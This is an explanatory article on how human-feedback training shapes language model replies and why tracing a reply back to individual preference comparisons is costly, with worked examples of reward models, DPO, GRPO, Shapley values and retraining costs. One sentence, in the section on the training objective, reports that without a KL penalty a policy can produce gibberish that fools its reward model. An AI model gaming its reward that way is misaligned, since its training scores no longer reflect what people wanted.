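# Tracing a language model's outputs back to human feedback, and why it costs so much

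## How human feedback changes a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its replies. In its classic form, people compare replies to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. A second network learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to produce replies that this network scores highly. Paul Christiano and colleagues popularised the method in 2017, using it on simulated robots and Atari games. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes it as the central method for fine-tuning the leading chatbots.

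People's judgements change a language model's replies through several stages of training. All the judgements affect the same set of numbers in the model, as does the rest of the training data, and the finished model contains no record of which judgement had which effect. Tracing a reply back to even one judgement is costly.

### What training adjusts

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It predicts the next token from the tokens so far, and writes a whole reply by repeating this step. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine its predictions, and modern models have billions to trillions of them (Lambert, 2026, *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*). Activations are the numbers the model computes from its parameters while it reads or writes a particular text, so they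 differ from text to text while the parameters stay the same.

In training, a single number called the loss measures the error in a model's predictions. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry gives how a small change in that parameter would change the loss. A training step changes every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) lists DeepSeek-V3 at 671 billion parameters, so its gradient would have 671 billion entries. Developers save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, as training proceeds.

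### From raw text to comparisons

Pretraining comes first and usually takes most of the time. The model predicts the next token across trillions of tokens of web pages, books, papers and code, and no person grades its predictions. Olmo 3 is a model family from the Allen Institute for AI with public data, code and checkpoints. Pretraining its 32-billion-parameter version took about 47 days, and everything afterwards, which developers call post-training, took about nine (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*).

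The classic post-training recipe comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. It starts with supervised fine-tuning. Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict those answers token by token. The resulting checkpoint usually serves as the reference model, meaning the model as it stood before preference training.

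Next, people judge the model's replies. Scores out of ten are noisy because people use the scale differently. Hugging Face's *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)* explains that rankings avoid much of this noise. The basic unit of feedback is a comparison, which *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) represents as a prompt, two replies and a label for the preferred one.

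About 40 contractors ranked replies for InstructGPT, between four and nine at a time, over some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine replies yields 36 comparisons, which are far from independent. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the comparisons into one pool, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, so they kept the comparisons from each prompt together. The contractors also agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time. Both facts complicate crediting or blaming a single comparison, because other comparisons from the same prompt carry much the same information and a different contractor might well have picked the other reply.

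### The reward model

The reward model is a network that reads a prompt and a reply and outputs one number. Developers typically build it from a language model by replacing the last layer. To connect its scores to people's choices they use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns a difference in scores into a probability:

P(people prefer B to A) = σ(r(B) − r(A)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

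Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. The loss on one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the label people actually chose:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose the reward model already scores B one point above A. If the label also favours B, the loss is 0.31. If the label favours A, the loss is 1.31, and the gradient on the score gap is about 2.7 times as large. So a comparison's effect depends on what the reward model has already learned from other comparisons, as well as on the comparison's own content.

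The loss depends only on the differences between rewards for replies to the same prompt. Adding ten points to each of those rewards leaves the loss unchanged, so a reward of 2 means nothing by itself.

The classic pipeline uses no human labels after this stage. The 31,000 prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used for reinforcement learning had no labels, and the contractors' preferences reached the language model only through the reward model's scores. Those scores are estimates, mostly for replies that nobody has read. In a cross-validation test, reward models predicted the choices of contractors in their training set 72.4% of the time and those of other contractors 69.6% of the time.

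### The objective and its ideal solution

In reinforcement learning the language model goes by the name of policy: a probability distribution over replies to a prompt. Training tries to make the following quantity as large as possible:

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average, over replies the policy writes, of the logarithm of the ratio of each reply's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy drifts from the reference model. The number β sets how heavily the objective penalizes this drift. Without the penalty, Hugging Face notes, the policy can end up writing gibberish that fools the reward model.

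This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) restate in *Direct Preference Optimization*:

new probability of y = reference probability of y × exp(reward of y / β) / Z

Training multiplies each reply's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. It then divides each product by Z, the sum of these products over all possible replies, so that the new probabilities add up to one.

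Take a prompt with only two possible replies, A and B, and set β to 1.

| Reply | Reference probability | Reward | Reference probability × exp(reward) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1 | 1.63 | 35.6% |
| B | 0.4 | 2 | 2.96 | 64.4% |

B rises from 40% to about 64.4%. It does not reach 100%, although its reward is higher, because the penalty for diverging that far from the reference model would outweigh the extra reward. Always answering B would score 2 − 0.92 = 1.08 on the objective, compared with 1.40 for leaving the reference model unchanged and 1.52 for the 64.4% solution. Lowering β to 0.5 would weaken the penalty and raise B to about 83%.

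A's probability fell even though its reward was positive, because the change in a reply's probability depends on its reward relative to the alternatives. A judgement about B therefore changes A's probability too. B ends at 64.4% partly because of its reward and partly because the reference model already gave it 40%. A reply to which the reference model gave almost no probability would need an enormous reward to become common.

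The formula describes an ideal that training a real model only approaches. Z is a sum over every possible reply, so even estimating it takes a lot of computation, and changing the parameters to raise B on one prompt also affects replies to other prompts.

### DPO, PPO and GRPO

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turned the ideal solution around so that it expresses the reward in terms of the policy: the reward of a reply equals β × log(policy probability / reference probability), plus a term containing Z. Both replies in a comparison answer the same prompt and share the same Z, so it cancels when one subtracts one reward from the other. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry loss gives

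loss = −log σ(β log[policy(chosen) / reference(chosen)] − β log[policy(rejected) / reference(rejected)])

This loss uses only probabilities that the policy and the reference model can compute, so a developer can train on a fixed file of comparisons without generating new text. Each update makes the chosen reply more likely relative to the rejected one, and the update is larger when the policy still ranks the pair wrongly.

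In the two-reply example, the log ratios at the ideal solution are 0.48 for B and −0.52 for A. They differ by exactly 1, as the original rewards do. If people preferred B in 73% of many comparisons, DPO's loss would be lowest when the model gave B that same 64.4% probability. With only one comparison, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the log ratios widens, so the final probabilities depend on the learning rate and on when training stops. Ettinger and colleagues found that stopping early mattered for performance.

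Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm used to train InstructGPT, learns from replies that the policy generates during training, called rollouts. The reward model scores each rollout, and another network, the value function, estimates the expected score. The advantage is roughly the actual score minus the expected score. PPO raises the probability of tokens with positive advantage, lowers it for the rest, and limits how far one round of updates can move the policy. InstructGPT's training also subtracted a KL penalty from the reward at every token.

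Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does not use a value function. It samples several rollouts for the same prompt and compares each one's reward with the rewards of the group. In the version that Ettinger and colleagues used, a rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. Suppose a group of eight contains five copies of A, each with a reward of 1, and three of B, each with a reward of 2. The average reward is 1.375, so each A has an advantage of −0.375 and each B an advantage of +0.625. Every token in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage. If all eight rollouts were B, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group, however high the reward.

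*WildTrace* (2026) also uses a group size of eight, to train a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. It limits updates with clipping thresholds of 0.2 and 0.272. Raising a favoured token's probability above 1.272 times its value at sampling does not improve the training objective any further, and neither does lowering a disfavoured token's probability below 0.8 times its value at sampling.

Ettinger and colleagues dropped the KL penalty from their reinforcement learning stage and report that this did not destabilise training or lead to over-optimisation. Without the penalty, the ideal solution above no longer describes the stage. The best policy in the example would now answer B every time, but clipping, small update steps and the end of training keep a real policy from going that far.

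### How much of current post-training is human feedback

In InstructGPT, people wrote the demonstrations and ranked the replies. Pipelines from 2025 and 2026 have replaced much of that labour, starting with the comparisons. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, the chosen reply in each pair came from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and the rejected reply from a 0.6-billion-parameter one, so the label records which model wrote the reply. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the wider mixture used for the version of Olmo 3 that answers without a long reasoning trace. No person picked the winner in 250,000 of the mixture's pairs. Half of these came from the same strong and weak models, and for the other half GPT-4.1 selected the winners and losers from the output of 23 models. The remaining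 10,000 pairs were multi-turn.

The rewards have also changed. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the reply, for instance by comparing a mathematical answer with a known solution. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this method as very similar to RLHF, except that the reward model becomes optional. For replies that no program can check, developers increasingly write rubrics. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains that rubrics split quality into explicit criteria, which a language model can judge separately before the results are combined into one reward.

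Olmo 3's reasoning model trained on roughly 105,000 prompts at this stage. About four fifths covered mathematics, coding and following precise instructions, with replies checked automatically. The rest were general chat, where another language model scored each reply from 0 to 1.

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) still uses a trained reward model, but combines it with rule-based checks and language-model judges. For instruction following, the checks and a judge supply the main signal, and the reward model adds a score for general quality. For style, judges grade replies from 0 to 2 against a written guide. For safety, a reply that a judge finds in breach of the company's policy receives the minimum reward, whatever its other scores. Microsoft AI uses this override because, in an audit, 87.8% of policy-breaking replies still got reward-model scores of 3 or more.

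People still write the policies, the rubrics and many of the prompts, and some attack the model to find its weaknesses. But if a model trained this way refuses a request, the cause may be a sentence in a policy document that a judge applied to thousands of rollouts. A search through the human comparisons could then find nothing, because none was involved.

It is harder to say how far the closed laboratories have gone in this direction. In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3's post-training, guesses that some human preference data is "still in the loop" but that synthetic data plays a much bigger part. Timbers adds that DPO has largely disappeared from the leading recipes, which now use preferences in the reward for reinforcement learning.

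Many of those recipes also train several specialist models and then merge their abilities into one. Microsoft AI trained separate specialists for science and competitive programming, for agentic work such as software engineering, and for helpfulness and safety. A single model then learned to imitate their outputs and went through a final, light round of reinforcement learning. Helpfulness and safety made up 33% of the examples in the imitation stage but only 2% of the tokens. So a preference that the helpfulness and safety specialist learned from its reward model reaches the final model mostly through the replies that specialist wrote.

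## What it means to explain the effect of feedback on an output

A claim that a comparison affected a reply is also a claim about a model that nobody trained, the one that the same training would have produced without that comparison. Philosophers call such claims counterfactual. On the simplest account, "c caused e" means that if c had not occurred, e would not have occurred. David Lewis's 1973 theory is the best-known version, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*.

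A language model assigns probabilities to replies, so the effect of a comparison is a difference between two probabilities:

effect = P(reply | actual model) − P(reply | same training without the comparison)

The idea goes back to the statisticians Cook and Weisberg, who called it case deletion in 1982. It is now usually called leave-one-out influence, the term used in the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022). Data attribution is the attempt to estimate such effects for each training example.

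In the two-reply example, B had a reward of 2.0 and ended with a probability of 64.4%. Suppose that without one particular comparison the reward model would have given B only 1.9, with everything else unchanged. B's probability would then have been 62.1%. The comparison's effect on B is +2.3 percentage points, and its effect on A is −2.3.

The same comparison would have changed B's probability much less if the reference model had given B a probability of 1% instead of 40%. The drop in reward from 2.0 to 1.9 would then have moved B from 2.7% to 2.4%, about a quarter of a point. In both cases, though, the logarithm of the odds of B against A falls by exactly 0.1. The choice of scale matters even more for long replies. If each token in a 200-token reply has a probability of 70%, the whole reply has a probability of about 10⁻³¹, so no comparison could change that probability by a visible number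 of percentage points. Researchers therefore usually measure the change in a log-probability or a loss, or in how often replies have some property, such as being a refusal.

We can also ask what would have happened if a comparison's label had been reversed, which is a larger change than deleting the comparison. Suppose the label favours B, and at that point in training the reward model already scores B one point above A. The comparison pushes the gap wider with a strength of 0.27. Deleting it removes that push, while reversing the label also adds a push of 0.73 in the opposite direction, for a total change of 1, or 3.7 times as much. Deletion is useful for asking whether a comparison was worth collecting, and reversal for asking what a different contractor's judgement would have done. A different judgement is a realistic possibility, since InstructGPT's contractors agreed only 72.6% of the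 time.

### Single replies and general habits

A micro-level explanation explains why the model gave one particular reply or token, while a macro-level explanation explains why a behaviour became more or less common across many replies. Suppose preference training raises the share of replies that open by praising the user's question from 2% to 30%, because such openings earned higher rewards. The rewards explain the increase at the macro level, but if training only added praise and never removed any, about one in fifteen of the praising replies would have opened that way anyway, and the rewards do not explain those.

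People often run the following questions together, although each needs different evidence.

| Question | Level | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| How much did preference training change this reply's probability? | Micro | The reply's probability under the policy and the reference model |
| Which tokens of the reply did it change? | Micro | The same probabilities, token by token |
| Which comparisons changed this reply? | Micro | A model retrained without them, or an estimate of one |
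| Why did a habit spread? | Macro | The habit's frequency over many prompts, and the rewards it earned |

The word "attribution" adds to the confusion because it has several meanings. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes finding a source that supports a statement from finding the training data that led the model to make it. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes three kinds: attribution to training data (data attribution), to parts of the input (feature attribution), and to parts of the network (component attribution).

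Explaining the effect of feedback is most often confused with feature attribution. SHAP, a widely used feature attribution method, hides different combinations of words from a model and gives each word a share of the resulting change in the output. Integrated gradients, another method, adds up the output's sensitivity to each part of the input as the input changes gradually from a blank baseline to the actual text. A developer can use either method to find which words of a prompt mattered for a reply, but both take the trained model as given.

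Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, used SHAP and a related method, LIME, to split a reward model's score for a whole reply among its tokens, then trained the policy on the resulting token-level rewards. A high value for "sorry" would show that the word raised the score for that reply, but not which comparisons had led the reward model to favour apologies. If two different sets of comparisons produced identical parameters, the SHAP values would also be identical, so they cannot show which set was responsible.

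### The log-ratio

It is cheap to measure how much preference training as a whole changed a reply. One runs the prompt and the reply through the policy once and through the reference model once, and subtracts:

log-ratio = log P(reply | policy) − log P(reply | reference model)

Because the reply already exists, each run takes only one forward pass, which gives the probability of every token in the reply. The measurement needs no training or gradients, but it needs both checkpoints, and companies that offer a model only through a chat window or an API don't usually release them.

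Under the ideal solution the log-ratio has an exact meaning, which follows from the formula that Rafailov and colleagues used to derive DPO:

log-ratio = reward / β − log Z

In the two-reply example, log Z is 1.52, so the log-ratios are 0.48 for B and −0.52 for A. Z cancels when we compare two replies to the same prompt, as it does in DPO, but not when we compare replies to different prompts, so a log-ratio of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another does not show that the first reply had the higher reward. Better measurement would not help, because Rafailov and colleagues proved that two reward functions lead to the same ideal policy if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt and not the reply.

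The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the log-ratio is a sum with one term per token. *TLRS-DPO* (2026) uses these terms to measure how far the policy departs from the reference model at each point in a reply. Suppose the only possible replies are A, "Yes, it is", and B, "No, it isn't". The first word then determines the rest under both models, so all of B's 0.48 comes from "No" and the remaining tokens get zero. This would be true even if the contractors had preferred B because of its last word. The token scores show where the policy shifts probability from one reply to another, which may not be the passage that people liked.

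The two often coincide. *From r to Q* (2024) coloured each token in two answers by its log-ratio under a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO. The tokens in the incorrect statements stood out, although the training labels covered only whole replies. This was a qualitative check on a small model. The pattern can also shift during training. In *Se-DPO* (2026), the ranking of tokens by log-ratio size moved closer to the final ranking as training went on, but the top fifth at earlier checkpoints overlapped only partly with the top fifth at the end.

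None of this identifies which feedback was responsible. B's log-ratio of 0.48 would be the same whether its reward came from a thousand contractors who liked short answers or from a handful who liked disagreement. It would also be the same if no comparison had included this prompt and the reward model had generalised from comparisons on other prompts.

### What token-level studies have found

The early studies compared chat models with the pretrained models they came from. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model answer 1,000 questions, always choosing its most probable token. They then looked up each token's rank in the pretrained model. The chat model's token ranked first at 77.7% of positions and in the top three at 92.2%. The tokens that ranked lower were mostly markers of style or caution, such as "Thank",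 "However" and "cannot".

The pretrained model was reading the chat model's text at every position, so their agreement doesn't show that the pretrained model would have written much the same replies on its own. If agreement at each position were independent, a pretrained model writing alone would match the chat model's first ten tokens only about 8% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, since Lin and colleagues found the largest shifts near the beginning.

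The results also do not isolate the effect of human preferences. Lin and colleagues tested two other chat models, Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct, that had gone through supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. These models also had few shifted tokens, many of them the same. So "However" and "cannot" can become more common without training on preference comparisons.

Another early study, *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), used a better baseline for this purpose, comparing models based on Mistral-7B after DPO with their own reference models. Most tokens changed little on average and a small subset changed a great deal, more so when the penalty for drifting from the reference model was weaker. *Nudging* (2024), which covered models of up to 70 billion parameters, found that pretrained and chat models disagreed more often where the pretrained model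 was uncertain. For safety training, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found most of the divergence in the first few tokens of the reply, where a refusal begins.

Newer models partly fit this picture. For reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) reports that words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively" are prominent among the shifted tokens. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) still uses the difference between a pretrained and a chat version of Qwen2.5-7B to identify safety-related tokens. But the shifts are not always concentrated at the start of a reply. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains a model to reason about safety, and the trained model diverged strongly from its base throughout its replies to safety prompts but stayed close to it on general ones.

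The most detailed recent evidence comes from *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026), which compares the next-token distributions of Qwen2.5-32B before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree and never exceeds log 2. On problems from the AIME 2024 competition, the divergence was close to zero at more than 98% of positions after training with SimpleRL, and at more than 83% after training with DAPO, a less constrained method. Supervised fine-tuning of the same model changed many more positions.

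The team then tested whether the few changed positions mattered. They let the original model write and substituted the trained model's choice only where the two diverged strongly. With SimpleRL, about 38 substitutions per reply, under 4% of the tokens, raised accuracy from 8% to above 25%, the trained model's level. Conversely, putting 29 of the original model's tokens into each of the trained model's replies lowered accuracy to about 8%. Most of the substituted tokens looked reasonable to a reader. This is stronger evidence than a map of log-ratios because the researchers changed the tokens and observed what followed. However, the rewards came from checking answers, so the experiment supports a claim about reinforcement learning in general more than one about human feedback. It also doesn't show which of the rewards led the trained model to make those 38 choices.

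### Two comparisons that would each suffice

Finding the responsible feedback again relies on the counterfactual definition, which can miss feedback that mattered when comparisons duplicate each other. Suppose two contractors preferred B to A, and either judgement alone would have raised B's reward from 1 to 2. With neither judgement, A and B have equal rewards and B's probability stays at the reference model's 40%. With one or both, it rises to 64.4%. Deleting just one comparison changes nothing, so by the definition neither had any effect, even though together they raised B's probability by 24.4 percentage points.

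The answer depends on what else is in the training set when one adds or removes a comparison:

| Way of assigning credit | Each comparison | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|
| Remove it from the full set | 0 | 0 |
| Add it to a set with neither | 24.4 points | 48.8 points |
| Average over both orders of adding them | 12.2 points | 24.4 points |

The last row is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result, and it is the only row whose sum matches the true joint effect. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (Bai and Zhi, 2026) proves the general pattern for an idealised training set of groups of interchangeable examples. In that setting, leave-one-out influence is zero for every example that has a duplicate, and the Shapley value divides a group's worth equally among its members. With a thousand interchangeable comparisons instead of two, each would get 0.024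 points. This division is fair, but a developer looking for the one comparison responsible would learn little from it.

The double-counting in the middle row is also a practical problem. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) points out that the standard way to score a group, adding up its members' individual influences, overestimates the effect of near-duplicates.

Comparisons in preference data often overlap. A single InstructGPT ranking, for example, could produce 36 of them. Deleting one comparison removes little information, so it makes more sense to delete the whole ranking, everything one contractor wrote, or every comparison that rewards an apology. *Generalized Group Data Attribution* (2024) gives another reason to use groups, which is that removing one of billions of training examples is unlikely to change the outputs to a statistically significant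 degree. Deleting a group makes the counterfactual more informative, but someone has to choose the group, and a bad choice can hide the relevant pattern just as deleting a single comparison does. For some behaviours, no small group may be responsible.

### A reply that might not recur

A difference in probabilities describes what two models tend to write, but a user usually wants to know about a particular reply they received. Suppose the model gave reply B once, when B had a probability of 64.4%. Without the comparison, that probability would have been 62.1%. The user wants to know whether they would still have received B in that case.

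Drawing a fresh reply from the other model does not settle this, because it would give A 37.9% of the time, mostly through chance unrelated to the comparison. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, instead hold the chance element fixed. They describe sampling as adding an independent random number to each candidate token's score, then choosing the token with the highest total. If the random numbers follow a Gumbel distribution, every token comes up with exactly its usual probability. One can then reuse the same random numbers with a different model. For a reply that already exists, their algorithm draws random numbers that would have produced its tokens.

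*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) gives an example in which a model assigns tokens A and B probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and produces A. Under a second model with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the same noise must produce A again, because the odds have moved in A's favour. In the running example, removing the comparison moves the odds against B, the reply that appeared. The same noise would then give B again in 62.1/64.4, or 96.4%, of cases and A in the other 3.6%. So the comparison probably made no difference to this reply, even though it made B more likely.

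That 3.6% depends on an assumption about the sampling mechanism. Ravfogel and colleagues note that two mechanisms can have identical probabilities and still imply different counterfactual replies. They chose the Gumbel version partly because it is simple and has precedent in models of human choice. They also adopt the computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy, in which comparing two models' distributions is a question about an intervention, and only the question about an individual reply is strictly counterfactual.

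Longer replies add another complication, because each token becomes input for the next. Ravfogel and colleagues had Llama 3 8B continue the openings of Wikipedia sentences, then regenerated the continuations from its instruction-tuned version with the same noise. In one case, an Egyptian weightlifter became a squash player. Instruction tuning surely wasn't aimed at that change, and searching for the training example behind the word "squash" would probably be a waste of effort. The difficulty mostly disappears when one averages over many replies.

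### Two runs with different seeds

Two training runs on identical data can give different models, because a random seed determines the order of the data and the initial values of any new parameters. In reinforcement learning, the seed also affects which rollouts the policy learns from. Suppose one seed gives B 64.4% with a comparison and 62.1% without it, while another gives 60% with it and 61% without it. The comparison's effect is +2.3 points under the first seed and −1 point under the second. Subtracting the second seed's 61% from the first seed's 64.4% gives 3.4 points, which mixes the effect of the comparison with the effect of the seed.

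The natural choice for explaining one existing model is to keep its seed. But even with the same seed, deleting an example can shift all the later ones into different batches. In *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, Dai and Gifford (2024) experimented on image generators and kept the order and batches the same by replacing the deleted picture with a black one. A developer could similarly keep a comparison in its place and give its loss a weight of zero.

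Learning what a comparison generally does requires averaging over random seeds. *LoRIF* (2026) reports such averages for 50 examples from a small training set of 1,024 text sequences. For each of 50 seeds, the researchers trained one model on the full set and 50 models that each lacked a different one of the 50 examples, which took 2,550 training runs in total.

Comparing only average outcomes can miss important effects of an example. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing the whole range of outcomes across training runs with and without the example. In a small regression task, removing one example barely changed the average prediction but made predictions vary far more from run to run. A ranking by average effect put a different example first.

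*f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya et al., 2025) shows why no single ranking of training examples can suit everyone. Deleting example d1 raises accuracy by 0.1% in every run, while deleting d2 raises it by 1% in one run out of ten. The average gain is the same, but a developer who will retrain only once can count on an improvement from deleting d1, while one who will keep the best of many runs has more to gain from deleting d2.

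### The choice of baseline model

The log-ratio also depends on which earlier model is used as the baseline. Suppose the pretrained model gave B a probability of 5%, supervised fine-tuning raised it to 40%, and preference training raised it to 64.4%. Measured from the pretrained model, B's log-ratio is 2.56. Supervised fine-tuning contributed 2.08 of that, or 81%, and preference training contributed 0.48. In percentage points, supervised fine-tuning contributed 35, or 59% of the increase, and preference training contributed 24.4. Crediting the whole change from the pretrained model to human preferences would greatly overstate their effect on either scale.

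Even after subtracting the right checkpoint, the measured effect of preference training depends on the supervised fine-tuning that came before it. Preference training adds 24.4 points to B after supervised fine-tuning. If the same rewards had acted directly on the pretrained model, the ideal solution would have raised B from 5% to only 12.5%, a gain of 7.5 points. Part of the increase is therefore due to the two stages jointly, much as it was with the duplicate comparisons.

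For recent pipelines, the last checkpoint before the final stage may be the wrong baseline. With Microsoft AI's model, using the checkpoint just before the last round of reinforcement learning would measure only the effect of that round. That baseline would already include the preferences the model learned by imitating the helpfulness and safety specialist, so subtracting it would remove their effect.

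## Why an exact answer is out of reach: retraining, gradients and curvature

A comparison's effect can be measured directly from its definition, by retraining the model without that comparison and taking the difference between the two results. This is feasible for one comparison. But nobody knows in advance which comparison to remove, so an exact search has to repeat the retraining for every one.

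The cost depends on the number of parameters (N), the number of comparisons (n), the total number of tokens in those comparisons (T), and the number of replies to explain. OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, is a convenient example because its preference data and its checkpoints from before and after DPO are public. *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, a study by the interpretability company Goodfire, reports 378,000 comparisons in the DPO set for the 7-billion-parameter version. The model's paper, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), gives 366,700 for that version and 377,700 for the 13-billion-parameter one. The two figures for the 7-billion-parameter version differ by about 3%, which is too little to matter for rough estimates, so the examples below use 378,000.

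### The cost of one training run

For each token, a model's forward pass uses every parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. The backward pass, which computes the gradient, takes about twice as many. One pass of training over T tokens therefore takes roughly

operations ≈ 6 × N × T

Converting this to hours requires some assumptions, so the results are rough estimates, not published measurements. Suppose an average comparison has 1,000 tokens, counting the prompt twice because the model reads it once with each reply. Suppose also that an Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip, performs 400 trillion operations per second, around 40% of its rated peak. OLMo 2's set then contains 378 million tokens, and one pass takes 1.6 × 10¹⁹ operations, or about 11 hours on one H100. At $2.50 an hour, the price Goodfire uses, that is about $28. DPO also needs the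 reference model's probabilities. If the developer hasn't saved them, computing them adds about a third to the time and price.

The weakest assumption is the sequence length. *Tulu 3* (2024), whose recipe OLMo 2 follows with some adjustments, capped DPO sequences at 2,048 tokens. If every sequence reached that cap, the pass would take 45 hours. Newer models write longer replies, and *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) reports a cap of 16,000 tokens.

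### Retraining without each comparison

With n comparisons, leave-one-out retraining takes n training runs, each omitting a different comparison. For OLMo 2, that means 378,000 runs of 11 hours each, or 4.2 million H100-hours, which would cost about $10 million. A single H100 would need 475 years. Total training time grows with the square of n, because doubling the number of comparisons doubles both the number of runs and the length of each.

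A large company could afford $10 million, but that pays for only a small model and one random seed. Suppose that removing a comparison lowers a model's refusal rate by 0.1 percentage points, and that the rate varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point. If a developer averages R runs with the comparison and R runs without it, the difference has a standard error of √(2/R) points. Reducing that to 0.05 points, half the effect, takes 800 seeds. For all 378,000 comparisons, the total rises to 3.3 billion H100-hours, or more than $8 billion. An effect ten times smaller would need a hundred times as many runs. Using the same seeds with and without the comparison reduces the noise, but only to the extent that the paired runs stay similar.

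*Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) reduces the computation needed for a related task, checking whether an attribution method works. The usual check retrains the model on random subsets of the data and correlates the method's predictions with the retrained models' outputs. Noise from the random seeds lowers the measured correlation. If noise accounts for half the variance in the outputs, a method with a true correlation of 0.8 will appear to have one of 0.57. The paper estimates the noise from repeated runs on the same subset and subtracts it. This assesses the method more accurately with fewer runs, but it does not measure the effect of any single comparison.

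RLHF researchers have mostly given up on retraining as a search method. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) trained models of up to about 7 billion parameters on roughly 100,000 comparisons and called attribution by retraining infeasible. In *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026) say that leave-one-out retraining became "computationally impossible" as models and datasets grew.

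That claim is fair for an exhaustive search but too strong for a limited number of runs. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 512 sequences of 128 tokens, then replayed the training 50 times, each time leaving out a different sequence. The 50 replays covered about 3.3 million tokens in total, less than 1% of the tokens in one pass over OLMo 2's comparisons. Goodfire retrained OLMo 2 on the real preference data after removing up to 30,000 comparisons at once. Retraining is a good way to test a suspicion about a particular group of comparisons, but with 378,000 candidates it is hopeless for forming that suspicion in the first place.

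### Scoring every subset

Shapley values, which share credit fairly between duplicate comparisons, cost far more. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, applied them to training data. With the usual scaling, the value of comparison i is

value(i) = (1/n) × Σ [V(S with i) − V(S)] / (number of subsets the same size as S)

The sum runs over every subset S of the other comparisons, and V(S) is the outcome of training on S, such as the probability of reply B. The sum gives 12.2 points to each of the two interchangeable comparisons discussed earlier. Ghorbani and Zou show that a scoring rule must take this form, up to a constant factor, if it meets three conditions. Data that never changes the outcome must score zero, data with equal effects must get equal scores, and when the outcome is a sum, each score must be the sum of the scores for the separate terms.

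An exact calculation needs V for all 2ⁿ subsets. For 378,000 comparisons, the number of training runs would have 113,790 digits. Ghorbani and Zou instead estimate the values by sampling. They shuffle the data, add one item at a time, retrain after each addition and record the change in V, then average over many shuffles. To save time, they stop partway through a shuffle once V is close to its value for the full set. Without that shortcut, a single shuffle of OLMo 2's comparisons would take 378,000 runs, each half the usual length on average, and would give only one noisy measurement per comparison. Their experiments included simple models such as logistic regression, trained on about 1,000 patients.

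The exponential growth is manageable when there are few groups. The prompts in the comparison set for OLMo 2's 7-billion-parameter model come from seven sources, which gives only 128 subsets. Training once on each subset would take about 700 H100-hours, or less than $2,000, for one seed. A developer could calculate an exact Shapley value for each source, but would still not know which of the many thousands of comparisons within a source mattered.

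### One gradient per comparison

An approach that takes less computation is to measure how each comparison pushed on the model's parameters. That push is the comparison's gradient, a list of N numbers, one per parameter. At two bytes per number, one gradient for a 7-billion-parameter model takes up 14 gigabytes. The gradients of all 378,000 comparisons take up 5.3 petabytes (5.3 million gigabytes), which would fill about 265 hard drives of 20 terabytes each.

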